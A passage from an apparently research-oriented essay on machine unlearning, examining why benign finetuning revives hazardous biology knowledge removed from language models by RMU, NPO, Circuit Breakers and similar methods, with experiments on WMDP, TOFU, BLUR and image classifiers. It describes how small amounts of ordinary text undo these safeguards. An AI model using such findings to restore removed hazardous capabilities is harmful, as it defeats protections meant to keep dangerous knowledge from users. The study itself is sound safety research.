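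Suppose that such a block fires fully on hazardous biology, partly on ordinary biology and hardly at all on a typical Wikipedia article. This is the scrambling mechanism from the counterexample to step 4, and a simple calculation shows how selectively finetuning can weaken it. Let $s$ be the strength of the block and $g$ the degree to which a text triggers it, and let the disruption add $s^2g^2/2$ to the loss. The gradient with respect to $s$ is $s g^2$, so after $n$ small steps of size $\eta$ the strength has fallen from $s_0$ to about

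$$s_n = s_0\, e^{-\eta g^2 n}.$$

If $\eta n = 12$, with $g = 0.5$ for general biology and $g = 0.05$ for Wikipedia, training on biology text removes 95% of the block and training on Wikipedia text removes 3%. The hazardous knowledge therefore returns only after training on biology.

Some of the evidence fits a trigger of this kind. The refusal-trained model of Łucki and colleagues recovered 80% of its lost score after training on ten biology questions, while the IDK-AP model in the LessWrong study recovered only 14% after training on mathematics. But the two studies used different models, methods and text formats. Recovering the lost score after RMU doesn't seem to require biology, since training on mathematics restored 92% of it in the Llama version.

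A defender of entanglement can reply that a broad trigger is itself a sign of entanglement. A block must detect hazardous text from the model's activations. If it also fires on ordinary biology, the activations for the two must be similar in the features that trigger it, and overlapping activations are one form of entanglement. The classifier experiments of Qian and colleagues support this, since relearning transferred more between sets that overlapped.

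The reply has some merit, but it doesn't establish enough for step 4. Two topics may have similar activations at the layer where the block operates even if the facts about them are stored in different weights. A broad trigger also doesn't prove that the activations were hard to tell apart. The published RMU model was trained with Wikipedia articles as the retain set, so its training did not reward a finer rule than "anything biological", even if the activations would have allowed one.

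Dang and colleagues found that the breadth of the trigger depends at least partly on training. When they added small amounts of random noise to the retain activations during unlearning, accuracy on the altered MMLU questions recovered substantially. The models also did better on college biology and computer security, while their WMDP scores stayed about as low as before. The original model and the forget set had not changed, so some of the earlier damage to ordinary biology was avoidable.

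The NPO and refusal-trained models of Łucki and colleagues are better evidence for entanglement, because finetuning on benign biology restored their hazardous knowledge even though their retain data had included ordinary biology questions. Either hazardous and benign biology were hard to separate, or the training separated them poorly, as it evidently did in other subjects.

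## The alternative that the model learned or inferred the knowledge anew

Entanglement and suppression both require that the hazardous knowledge was still in the weights after unlearning. But unlearning may have removed it, and the benign finetuning may have restored it. Step 1 of the argument for entanglement would then be false, because the finetuning text would have supplied the knowledge, either directly or by giving the model enough information to infer it.

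### How benign text can carry hazardous knowledge

Two corpora can share facts without sharing any documents. Scientific papers repeat each other's findings, and a single sentence in a review article may state the main result of a paper in the forget corpus. The keyword filter on WMDP's general-biology corpus can miss a fact stated in unusual terms.

A model can infer a hazardous fact from text that contains none by combining the text with what it still knows. An answer extracted from an unlearned language model therefore does not always mean that unlearning failed, which is one reason Siddiqui and colleagues give for studying image classifiers instead.

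Finetuning can also improve a model's guesses. With more knowledge of biology, a model can rule out more of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, so its score will rise a little even on questions whose answers it was never trained on.

It is implausible that the model learned or inferred the knowledge anew when finetuning on ten biology samples or on school mathematics revived it. With a thousand samples or more, the amount of text is no longer small enough to rule out either explanation.

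### Why the test needs a reference model

Some checks require fewer resources, but each has a limitation. Searching the finetuning text for answers will find facts stated there but miss those that can be inferred from it. Finetuning the original model on the same text reveals little, because that model already knows most of the answers it can learn. A model that was never trained on the field would have more to learn, but it might lack the background knowledge needed to draw the inferences.

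A reference model has the background knowledge but not the hazardous facts, so anything it gains from finetuning must come from the text or from combining the text with what it already knew. The reference model and the unlearned model must be finetuned identically, with the same learning rate and number of steps, because a longer run gives a model more chance to learn.

Let $s_u$ and $s_f$ be the unlearned model's scores before and after finetuning, and $g_0$ and $g_f$ the reference model's. Researchers have compared the two models in two ways:

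$$\text{level gap} = s_f - g_f, \qquad \text{excess rise} = (s_f - s_u) - (g_f - g_0).$$

The two measures are equal if both models had the same score before finetuning, but unlearning often lowers the score too much or too little. Suppose the reference model, which never saw the forget set, scores 40% throughout because it can work out some of the answers, and unlearning pushed the other model down to 25%. If finetuning brings the unlearned model up to 40%, the excess rise is 15 points, but the level gap is zero because the model has ended up with no more knowledge than the reference model. The level gap is misleading when unlearning lowers the score too little, because it also counts knowledge that was never removed.

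### Image classifiers finetuned on their retain set

The clearest results come from models that take little compute to retrain. In their main experiment, Siddiqui and colleagues trained a small classifier, ResNet-18, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The forget set was 500 atypical images from the 5,000 in the airplane class. They applied a dozen unlearning methods, each for 100 passes through the data, and then finetuned each model for ten passes through the retain set, which contained none of the forget images.

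The classifier retrained without the 500 airplanes recognised slightly under half of them, and its accuracy hardly changed with finetuning. Several unlearned classifiers also started near 50%, but finetuning on the retain set brought them to nearly 100%. These included the classifiers unlearned with Circuit Breakers, SCRUB and random relabelling. SCRUB trains the model's outputs on the forget images to differ from the original model's, and random relabelling gives each forget image a new random label at every step. Because these classifiers and the retrained one started at about the same accuracy, the level gap and the excess rise are both close to 50 points.

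The retrained classifier had already learned all it could from the retain set, and it recognised only half of the airplanes. Unlearning might have damaged the other classifiers and given them something to relearn, but anything they could relearn from the retain set was already available to the retrained classifier. Any recovery beyond that level must have come from what the unlearned classifiers still stored.

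The method Siddiqui and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting trains a classifier on the retain set alone, with a penalty that shrinks the weights. After one pass, the classifier still recognised every forget image, but after 100 passes it recognised only 41.75% of them. Ten more passes through the same retain images, without the penalty, raised this to 66.14%. The classifier had seen the retain images throughout the decline, so it is unlikely to have learned the missing labels from them afterwards.

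The experiment works only because the forget images were atypical. A classifier recognises a typical airplane whether or not that picture was in its training set, so the retrained classifier's accuracy on typical forget images was essentially perfect before any finetuning. Random relabelling made a classifier fail on these images, and finetuning on the retain set then restored perfect accuracy. The recovered fraction is then 1, but the level gap is zero, so the result cannot show whether the classifier had retained information about those particular images or was generalising from other airplanes. Choosing the forget images at random gave much the same outcome, since most images are typical.

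WMDP probably contains some questions whose answers follow from general biology and others about isolated facts that a model must have read somewhere. A model could infer the first kind of answer again once finetuning had repaired its knowledge of general biology, so only the return of isolated facts is good evidence that unlearning left them in the weights. An overall WMDP score does not separate the two kinds of question.

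Siddiqui and colleagues also tried a forget set of 500 atypical images from all ten classes. The retrained classifier did very badly on them both before and after finetuning, while several unlearned classifiers again reached nearly 100% accuracy. Adding some of the forget images to the finetuning data helped the retrained classifier slightly with the remaining airplanes, but not with the remaining atypical images. This is to be expected, because learning to recognise one atypical image does not help with an unrelated one.

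The two models need to be compared after finetuning as well as before, because they can look alike before it. Siddiqui and colleagues ran a simple membership-inference test, which uses a model's losses to predict whether an image was in its training data. The test was right 52.2% of the time for the retrained classifier and 51.6% for the SCRUB classifier, compared with 50% for guessing. By this test the SCRUB classifier had forgotten the images, yet it recovered almost all of them after finetuning.

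Finetuning on held-out test images revived less of the forgotten knowledge than finetuning on retain images, which suggests that finetuning on retain images leads the classifier back towards its original solution. The classifier first learned the retain and forget images together, so weights that fit all the retain images very closely are likely to be near the weights that fitted both sets. The test images were not used in that training, and fitting them can move the weights away from that solution. Siddiqui and colleagues see a parallel in language models that train repeatedly on the same sequence of documents and begin to recover a document shortly before it appears again.

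This comparison is less well supported than the main result because it covers only SCRUB. CIFAR-10 also has only a fifth as many test images as retain images, so the same number of passes over the test images takes fewer training steps, which might explain part of the difference.

The results on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, show how far the two measures can diverge. The table gives percentage accuracy on atypical forget images before and after finetuning on the retain set. Siddiqui and colleagues designed the methods in the last two rows to move the weights further from the original ones.

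| Classifier | Before | After | Level gap | Excess rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 67.5 | 63.5 | – | – |
| SCRUB | 85.7 | 93.4 | 29.9 | 11.7 |
| Weight distortion | 74.0 | 78.9 | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Weight-distance regularisation | 84.4 | 73.9 | 10.3 | −6.6 |

SCRUB ended about 30 points above the retrained classifier, but it had started 18 points above, so much of the gap was knowledge that SCRUB had never removed. With weight-distance regularisation, finetuning on the retain set continued the forgetting. Siddiqui and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so differences of a few points in this table may not be reliable, but the jump from 50% to nearly 100% on CIFAR-10 is too large to be explained by variation between runs.

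The CIFAR-10 result supports step 3 of the entanglement argument, that the knowledge survived unlearning, but not step 5. The retrained classifier mislabeled the atypical images, so their labels do not follow from the other images. Finetuning on benign data can therefore restore nearly all the forgotten knowledge even when it cannot be inferred from the retained knowledge.

### Facts that predict one another

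Many facts about the world are less isolated than the labels of odd photographs, so a reference model can recover some of them too. This happened in the knowledge-graph experiments of *When Forgotten Facts Return*, where every model received the same update after unlearning. The update consisted of true facts, some from the retained part of the graph and others new to the model, and included none of the forgotten facts.

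TransE, one of the three kinds of embedding in the study, makes it easy to see how a retrained model can recover a fact. It stores a vector for each entity and each relation. Apart from a rescaling step, it ranks a fact highly when the first entity's vector plus the relation's vector comes close to the second entity's vector. Suppose that most people in a graph live in the city where they work. Training will then make the vectors for "works in", $w$, and "lives in", $l$, nearly equal. If the update includes the fact that a certain person works in a certain city, training moves the person's vector $p$ until $p + w$ is close to the city's vector $c$. It follows that

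$$p + l \;\approx\; c + (l - w) \;\approx\; c,$$

so the model now ranks that city highly as the person's home. It does so even if nobody ever trained it on where the person lives.

An unlearned model can make the same inference, and that part of its recovery is not a failure of unlearning. The study therefore subtracts it. It scores a model by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages one divided by the position of the correct answer in the model's ranking, so that a correct answer in fourth place counts 0.25. Write $\theta_u$ for the unlearned model, $\theta_g$ for the retrained one, and $\operatorname{upd}(\theta)$ for a model after the update. The leakage is

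$$\big[\mathrm{MRR}(\operatorname{upd}(\theta_u)) - \mathrm{MRR}(\theta_u)\big] - \big[\mathrm{MRR}(\operatorname{upd}(\theta_g)) - \mathrm{MRR}(\theta_g)\big],$$

with every MRR computed on the forgotten facts. This is the excess rise. If the update moved the answer to a forgotten question from 20th to 4th place in the unlearned model, and from 20th to 10th in the retrained one, the rises would be 0.20 and 0.05. The leakage would be 0.15, and a quarter of the apparent revival would be inference.

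Inference did not account for the revivals in the study. GraphDPO, an existing unlearning method, ranked the forgotten facts in one of the graphs almost as low as the retrained model did. The update then caused an excess rise about as large as the drop from unlearning. GraphDPO and a second existing method leaked on every graph and with every kind of embedding tested.

The retrained model's own rise also gives a rough measure of inferential entanglement. A retain-only test without a reference model measures only the combined effect of this entanglement and any knowledge that survived in the weights.

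### Answers from a model that never saw them

A model can answer some of TOFU's questions without training on the invented authors they concern, even though invented facts should be safer because a model cannot have read them anywhere else. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used the largest TOFU forget set, which has 400 questions, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer revealed the target information. Llama-3.1-8B revealed it for 98.25% of the questions after training on all the invented authors, and for 23.75% (95 questions) after training only on the retain set.

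Kim and colleagues attribute this to regularities in TOFU, which a model can pick up from the authors it does see. One question is what inspiration a writer drew from his home city, Baku. The expected answer mentions its rich culture, history and bustling life. The model that had never seen this answer mentioned a rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere. These details are easy to guess. The judge was supposed to count only information that the question did not give away, but a stricter judge might have counted fewer cases.

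RMU reduced the rate to 4.00% and NPO to 8.50%, both well below the retrained model's 23.75%. Kim and colleagues did not finetune these models further, but finetuning that merely got the RMU model to write sensible answers again could raise its rate by about 20 points without restoring any memory of the authors. If the retrained model gains nothing from benign finetuning, as *When Forgotten Facts Return* reports, subtracting its rise would leave all 20 points counted as leakage, whereas the level gap would correctly be near zero.

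### Independent facts held out from finetuning

Deeb and Roger try to rule out inference by choosing unrelated facts. They divide the facts into five groups and unlearn all of them. They then finetune the model on the 628 questions in four of the groups and test it on the 157 questions in the fifth. If the facts are independent, this finetuning should not help a model answer the questions in the fifth group if it never knew those facts.

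Deeb and Roger could check whether models inferred the answers anew for one of their datasets, which pairs random names with random birth years. A reference model that had never trained on the birth years scored at most 31.2% on the held-out group after the same finetuning. Guessing would score 25%, and the margin of error on two runs of 157 questions is about 5.5 points. Deeb and Roger also report the best result over several learning rates and training lengths, which makes a lucky score more likely. Models that had learned the birth years and then unlearned them returned to nearly their original accuracy, so they cannot have inferred the answers from the finetuning data.

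Deeb and Roger also built a model in which the facts had certainly survived unlearning. They first trained only the lower half of the layers on the birthdays, until the model answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then froze those layers and trained the upper half to unlearn some of the birthdays, using other people's birthdays as the retain set. Accuracy fell to 32% on the forgotten birthdays and 72% on the retained ones. Finetuning on some of the forgotten birthdays brought accuracy on the rest of them back up to 92%, a recovered fraction of 0.91.

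All the finetuning facts in these experiments came from the forget set, so they are not retain-only tests. Relearning those facts may disable an inhibitor that they share with the held-out facts. The results are strong evidence for step 3, but they do not show whether benign text would have the same effect. A retain-only version of the last experiment would finetune the model on the retained birthdays. Nobody can infer one random birthday from another, so if the forgotten birthdays came back, the model must still have stored them.

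The design is harder to apply to hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger manually checked the most similar questions left in their filtered version of WMDP, but they lacked a model trained without the material. They also note that the method does not suit general capabilities such as coding, which are hard to divide into independent parts.

### Models pretrained on filtered data

Filtering the pretraining data can produce something close to a reference model for hazardous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on unfiltered data and scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. For the others, they first removed documents containing terms associated with the WMDP biology forget corpus. In some versions, they then used a classifier to check part of the flagged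 documents and restored those it classed as harmless.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of finetuning on about 300 million tokens of hazard-related text. The RMU model of Łucki and colleagues regained 92% of its lost score from at most about 10,000 tokens of general biology, about 30,000 times less text. The studies used different base models and finetuning settings, but these are unlikely to explain so large a gap. If a model without the knowledge acquires it slowly even from text about the hazard, an unlearned model probably did not acquire it from so little general biology.

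O'Brien and colleagues also tested benign finetuning on Wikitext. Up to 12,000 steps left the filtered models' WMDP scores unchanged. The same finetuning quickly undid Circuit Breakers, which they had applied to the unfiltered model. All these models had the same architecture and amount of pretraining, so the filtered models are close to a proper control for WMDP. The comparison shows that the model with Circuit Breakers did not regain its WMDP performance by learning the material from Wikitext.

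Wikitext is general text, however, so this result does not show how much a filtered model would learn or infer from general biology. The filtered models are also imperfect references. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and their stricter filter discarded 8–9% of all documents, including harmless ones that contained the listed terms. A model that has missed some ordinary biology may be worse at inferring hazardous facts than one that missed only the forget set, in which case using it as the reference would make new learning look less likely than it is.

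Filtering does not always produce such resistance. Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that a genomic model trained on filtered data quickly gained the missing capability when finetuned on related data. This experiment did not test finetuning on benign data alone. Fast recovery alone therefore does not show that a model had the knowledge before finetuning, because some models can generalise quickly from related material.

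For language models, the closest control would be to finetune a filtered model and an unlearned one on the same general-biology text. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so this would not require another pretraining run. If both models improved equally and reached similar scores, learning from the text or inferring from it could explain the revival. If only the unlearned model improved, either it must have kept something the filtered model never had, or unlearning must have damaged knowledge of ordinary biology that finetuning then repaired. Testing both models on harmless biology questions would help distinguish these two explanations.

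## The alternative that wording, test format or training length explains the revival

By finetuning an unlearned model and a reference model on the same text, researchers can show that the revived knowledge came from the weights, but not why that text revived it. The case for entanglement depends on general biology text working because of its subject, but the text's style or the number of training steps could also explain the revival. It also depends on higher scores reflecting more usable knowledge, and scores can rise for other reasons.

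### Texts at three distances from the topic

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) examined the role of subject matter with BLUR, a benchmark that supplies finetuning texts at three levels of relevance to the forgotten topic. For WMDP, the most relevant text is the set of generated paragraphs from *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, which covers topics from 15 WMDP questions. The next is general college biology written by the language model Claude, and the least relevant is 20 paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, a mock-Latin filler text.

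BLUR has similar sets for two other tasks. For the Harry Potter novels, the close text is about Harry and the middle text is about wizards and magic. For RWKU, a benchmark in which models must forget 200 famous people, the close text is about films and celebrities and the middle text is about car brands. The filler is the same for all three tasks.

The score, ROUGE-L recall, compares the model's written answer with its original answer from before unlearning. It is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both answers, divided by the length of the original answer. It therefore measures similarity to the original answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

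| Task | Unlearning method | Unlearned | After close text | After middle text | After filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 0.291 | 0.491 | 0.348 | 0.292 |
| Harry Potter | NPO | 0.280 | 0.492 | 0.334 | 0.286 |
| Harry Potter | SCRUB | 0.183 | 0.422 | 0.370 | 0.300 |
| WMDP | Gradient ascent | 0.122 | 0.310 | 0.167 | 0.155 |
| WMDP | NPO | 0.080 | 0.261 | 0.169 | 0.146 |
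| WMDP | SCRUB | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.261 | 0.242 |
| RWKU | Gradient ascent | 0.183 | 0.286 | 0.275 | 0.158 |
| RWKU | NPO | 0.109 | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.096 |
| RWKU | SCRUB | 0.301 | 0.326 | 0.309 | 0.255 |

The close text revived the most in eight of the nine rows, and the BLUR paper concludes that more relevant text tends to revive more. For the retain-only test, however, the most important comparison is on WMDP, between the middle text (college biology, which is same-domain) and the filler (mock Latin). College biology revived only 0.01 to 0.02 more than mock Latin. The large gap for gradient ascent and NPO is between the close text and everything else, and the close text started from the benchmark's own questions. Even taken at face value, these figures give little support to a special link between hazardous biology and biology in general.

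### Equal numbers of training steps

*Rethinking Benign Relearning*, by Yoon and colleagues, argues that much of the ordering comes from the experiment's design. The three texts differ in size, and BLUR finetunes for one pass through each, so a model takes more training steps on a larger text. A pass through the filler's 20 paragraphs may take only two steps, assuming each paragraph is one example and the batch size is 16, as in that paper.

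The score also goes up and down during training, so the result depends on when researchers measure it. After NPO on WMDP, one pass through the close text took the same number of steps as one pass through the middle text, but after two steps the score was higher with the middle text.

Yoon and colleagues therefore gave every text the same number of steps (9 for WMDP, 30 for Harry Potter and 4 for RWKU), measured the score after each step and reported the highest. Most of the close text's advantage disappeared. The middle text often did nearly as well, and on Harry Potter the filler matched the other two.

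This is good evidence against the ordering in BLUR, but it doesn't show that subject matter is irrelevant. The highest score within a budget measures how much a text can revive, not how quickly, so it wouldn't reflect any speed advantage a text had because of its subject. On WMDP, the close and middle texts are both about biology, so a tie between them doesn't rule out an effect of biology as a whole. Yoon and colleagues name only the Harry Potter task as one where the filler caught up. If the filler did do worse on WMDP, that might be because it isn't English rather than because of its subject.

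### Same form, different authors

Yoon and colleagues propose that what matters is syntactic similarity, meaning similar wording and sentence structure. They measure it with the Levenshtein distance $d$, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. For strings $s_1$ and $s_2$ of lengths $|s_1|$ and $|s_2|$, the similarity is

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}.$$

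For example, "Ann is a vet" and "Bob is a spy" both have 12 characters, counting spaces. Six substitutions turn one into the other, so their similarity is 0.50. "Dogs trust Ann" has 14 characters and is 12 edits away from "Ann is a vet", so the similarity is only 0.14, although both sentences are about Ann. The similarity of two datasets is the average over all pairs of sentences.

The main experiment used a Llama-2-7B chat model that had learned TOFU's 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of them. In the test, the model had to give the full name of an unlearned author from details such as date and place of birth. The first finetuning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as their awards or genres, and had a similarity of 0.23 to the test questions. The second set contained questions in the same form as the test questions, but for the full names of authors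 in the retain set, and had a similarity of 0.45.

The same-form questions revived more under gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. For one comparison, the table shows the share of forgotten names that the model gave in full.

| Finetuning steps | Same authors, other questions | Other authors, same form |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 23 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 35 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 47 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

A model that had never seen the ten authors named none of them after finetuning on either set. The names must therefore have survived in the unlearned model's weights. This supports step 3 of the entanglement argument, although the text that revived the names was about other people.

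Only finetuning on the same-form set is a retain-only test, because the questions about the same authors come from the forget set. The failure of those questions is more surprising because they contain the forgotten names. It also suggests that the two sets differ in more than wording. The same-form questions train the model to produce a name from a description, as the test requires, while the others mostly give the name and ask for a detail. Some of the same-form set's advantage may therefore come from practising the tested task.

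Yoon and colleagues attribute the effect to how gradient ascent lowers probabilities. TOFU answers share stock openings, and unlearning suppressed these openings more than the names that follow. When the researchers supplied the opening, the unlearned model completed it with the correct name about 90% of the time. Finetuning on other authors' names restores the opening, and the model then produces the forgotten name. This fits both the suppression account and the kernel account of benign relearning.

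In the unlearned model, the gradients of the same-form questions were also much closer to those of the test questions than the gradients of the questions about the same authors. This is entanglement in the sense of aligned gradients, but it may come from the unlearning. To test a remedy, Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the forget questions before unlearning, which lowered their similarity to the same-form set from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of this unlearning, the same-form set no longer revived any names. The original model and the forgotten facts had not changed, so the earlier revival depended on how the model had unlearned them. (Paraphrasing also sped up forgetting, so 50 steps may simply have gone deeper.)

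### From invented authors to scientific prose

Wording is unusually likely to have an effect in TOFU, because its questions and answers follow a few templates, while scientific prose is much more varied. In BLUR, the similarity between finetuning text and forget set is between 0.18 and 0.23 for every task and level of relevance. Yoon and colleagues argue that these small differences account for much of BLUR's ordering, but unrelated English sentences share many characters by chance. On WMDP and RWKU, the more relevant text is also more similar, so the figures can't separate the effect of relevance from that of wording.

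How the model acquired the knowledge may also affect whether it can be revived. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning can look more robust on facts taught by finetuning than on facts from pretraining. Text about the right subject revived nothing in TOFU, but it might revive knowledge from pretraining.

Yoon and colleagues ran two more realistic tests. In the first, Llama-2-7B, which knew the Harry Potter novels from pretraining, unlearned a set of trivia and fan discussion. Finetuning the model on paragraphs about Harry Potter then had little effect on its score on ten trivia questions, even though the paragraphs contained full or partial answers to five of them. Finetuning on trivia questions and answers about other fictional worlds raised the score substantially, sometimes above its original level.

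That last result suggests that the model was learning to answer trivia questions. The base version of Llama-2 isn't trained as a chat assistant, and the judge, GPT-4o, gave higher scores to responses that answered the question better, so examples of short, direct answers could raise the score without restoring any knowledge. Giving the original model the same finetuning would provide a control. If its score also rose, that much of the unlearned model's gain would not be a revival.

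In the second test, Zephyr-7B unlearned WMDP's forget corpus, which consists of scientific papers. The researchers took a few paragraphs from one paper, wrote five questions about them and made two finetuning sets. One kept the paper's sentences but replaced the words that answered the questions with unrelated ones. The other contained nonsense questions in the same form as the original five. Finetuning on the altered sentences restored the score almost completely within about 24 steps, while finetuning on the nonsense questions did much less. In this case, similarity to the unlearned text mattered more than similarity to the test.

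This is the most relevant of their experiments to WMDP, but it doesn't fully separate wording from subject. The altered sentences kept the abbreviated names that the questions asked about and several technical phrases, so a model could still recognise the topic. There were also only five questions. A passage on the same topic in quite different words would have been a useful comparison.

The same difficulty affects the main evidence on WMDP. The ten biology samples that Łucki and colleagues used on the RMU model also came from papers, so they share both a subject and the conventions of scientific writing with the forget corpus. Finetuning on papers from another science, such as geology, would show how much those conventions contribute, and finetuning on biology dialogues or school lessons would show the effect of the subject without them.

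A result from *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* counts against wording alone as the explanation. Gradient ascent had reduced a model's multiple-choice score on WMDP to 24.7%. Finetuning on relevant general text raised the score to 47.8% when the text was in English and 43.8% when it was in German, while gibberish left it at 25.1%. The gain from German was 83% of the gain from English, although the two languages share few everyday words. Technical terms often look alike in both, which may explain part of the German gain. It would also help to test fluent German text on an unrelated subject.

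In the same study's two-keyword example, the two factors seem to work together. The model had memorised and then unlearned lists of names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony". The table below shows how often it produced the pair again after finetuning on various texts.

| Finetuning text | Pair produced |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
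| Gibberish | 9% |

The name "Anthony" in an unfamiliar setting did no better than gibberish, and a familiar kind of list without the name did only a little better. Wording and subject also can't explain every revival, because school mathematics restored 92% of the lost biology score in one RMU model, and it resembles the forgotten papers in neither wording nor subject. The next step is to vary the two independently in a single experiment.

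### Multiple choice and written answers

A multiple-choice score can also rise because finetuning restores the model's ability to match an answer to its letter, especially if the finetuning text consists of four-option questions. To measure this effect, a researcher can finetune another copy of the unlearned model for the same number of steps on four-option questions about an unrelated subject.

It also helps to have the model write its answers. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu and colleagues did both with an RMU version of Zephyr-7B that they finetuned on benign text related to WMDP questions. GPT-4 graded the written answers from 1 to 10.

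| Zephyr-7B | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.8% | 5.92 |
| After RMU | 30.9% | 1.89 |
| After RMU and finetuning | 48.1% | 2.24 |
| After RMU, resetting a layer and finetuning | 40.3% | 4.84 |

Finetuning recovered 83% of the lost score on multiple-choice questions but only 9% on written answers, most of which repeated a single token. The measured revival is therefore large or almost absent depending on the test format.

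The last row of the table helps to explain the difference. Before finetuning, the researchers zeroed the weights of the layer that RMU had corrupted. The recovered fraction was then 0.73 on written answers and 0.45 on multiple choice. Zeroing weights cannot add knowledge, so much of what the model needed to write its answers was probably still in the other layers. Its earlier failure to write them was poor evidence that the knowledge had gone. The high multiple-choice score also did not mean that anyone could get useful text out of the model.

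The size of the drop from unlearning also depends on the test. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examined a model that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter. The model did well on its developers' measure of forgetting, but it answered questions about the novels as well as the original model did. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared 12 unlearning methods and found that models with the same amount of forgetting on WMDP's multiple-choice questions could differ greatly in their open answers. Reporting the recovered fraction for both multiple-choice and open-answer tests would show such differences.

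### Repair of a damaged model

When a test uses written answers, finetuning on any fluent text may raise scores by repairing a model that could no longer write coherently. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives an example of such a model, which wrote "always" over and over after gradient ascent.

The WMDP models in BLUR had this kind of damage. Hu, Kale and colleagues measured the perplexity of the models' answers to harmless questions on subjects such as astronomy and sociology. Perplexity is high when a language model, in this case the original one, gives a text low probability, and fluent answers score low. The original model's answers had a perplexity of 1.4. After unlearning, it was 108 for gradient ascent, 101 for NPO and 2.4 for SCRUB. The first two methods also had much larger revivals, with the close text raising their scores by 0.19 and 0.18, compared with 0.07 for SCRUB.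 Repaired fluency may explain some of this difference, though SCRUB had also forgotten less to begin with.

Another problem is that BLUR's WMDP questions are about biology and chemistry, while the models had unlearned biology and cybersecurity. A higher score on the chemistry questions would therefore mostly reflect recovery of knowledge that unlearning had damaged by accident.

The control is to ask harmless questions on subjects far from the hazard, such as astronomy, before and after the same finetuning. The BLUR paper includes such questions but treats performance on them as out of scope for its finetuning tests. Questions on ordinary biology are less useful for detecting general repair, because entanglement would also raise their scores along with those on hazardous questions.

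### Which checkpoint to report

Recovery can peak and then decline, so researchers have to decide which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) to report. In a TOFU example from *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, a model was asked for the title of a book it had been trained to forget. After 15 steps of finetuning it invented a title, after 30 it gave the right one, and after 48 it gave a variation on the title in the prompt.

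Reporting the best checkpoint avoids missing such a peak but biases the result upward, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. If a model guesses on 100 four-option questions, its score has a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The best of nine independent scores would then average about 31%, six points above chance, which could be mistaken for a revival. With the 1,273 biology questions of WMDP, the bias is under two points, and it is smaller still when the checkpoints come from one run and resemble each other. It is larger in tests with five or ten questions. One solution is to choose the checkpoint on half the questions and report its score on the other half. The original model and any reference model need the same treatment, since their scores fluctuate too.

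When a test finds no revival, the training may have been too short. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) repeats a recommendation from research on attacks against AI systems to plot success against the number of steps and check that doubling the steps does not increase it. It also describes earlier work on two defences against finetuning, RepNoise and TAR, in which a different random seed, learning-rate schedule, prompt template or dataset was enough to overturn the original conclusions. A claim that one text revives more knowledge than another therefore requires testing each text with several seeds and learning rates.

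Studies that finetune for the same number of steps may not train their models by the same amount. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA revived forgotten names faster than finetuning all the weights. O'Brien and colleagues note that published finetuning tests also differ in their models, data, batch sizes and other settings. It is therefore much easier to judge the effect of a text's subject or wording within one study than by comparing recovered fractions from several.

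## Measuring and varying entanglement directly

Step 4 of the argument for entanglement is that benign finetuning revives hazardous knowledge because benign and hazardous knowledge share structure. More controls on the finetuning can rule out other explanations, but they provide no direct evidence of shared structure. To get that evidence, researchers could measure how much structure pairs of domains share before unlearning and check whether domains that share more show larger revivals. Better still, they could train models that differ in how much structure the domains share, then apply the same unlearning and finetuning to each. Existing studies have done parts of this, mostly with harmless topics.

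### A score for entanglement

In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao and colleagues measured entanglement in image classifiers. Let $\phi_i$ be the embedding of image $i$, meaning its activations just before the output layer. Write $\mu_R$ and $\mu_F$ for the average embeddings of the retain and forget sets, and $\mu$ for the average over all the images. The entanglement score is

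$$\frac{\frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{i \in D_R}\lVert \phi_i-\mu_R\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|D_F|}\sum_{j\in D_F}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_F\rVert^2}{\frac12\left(\lVert\mu_R-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_F-\mu\rVert^2\right)}.$$

The numerator is the spread within the two sets and the denominator is the separation between them, so a high score means the sets overlap. Suppose each embedding is a single number, with retained images at 0 and 2 and forgotten images at 4 and 6. The score is then 0.5. If the forgotten images move to 2 and 4, the score rises to 2.

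Zhao and colleagues built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement scores. They judged each unlearned classifier by how closely its accuracy on the forget, retain and test images matched that of a retrained classifier. All the methods did worse at high entanglement than at low. Methods that relabel the forgotten images were affected most, perhaps because forcing a wrong label on one image also changes the classifier's predictions for retained images close to it.

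However, the forget sets contained different images. Zhao and colleagues had sorted the images by distance from the overall average embedding and taken each set from a different part of the list, so the sets may also have differed in how typical their images were. They also found that unlearning is harder when the classifier has memorised the forget images, and it tends to memorise atypical ones. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* has a similar limitation, since it compares image generators made to forget different concepts.

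### Training models with more or less entanglement

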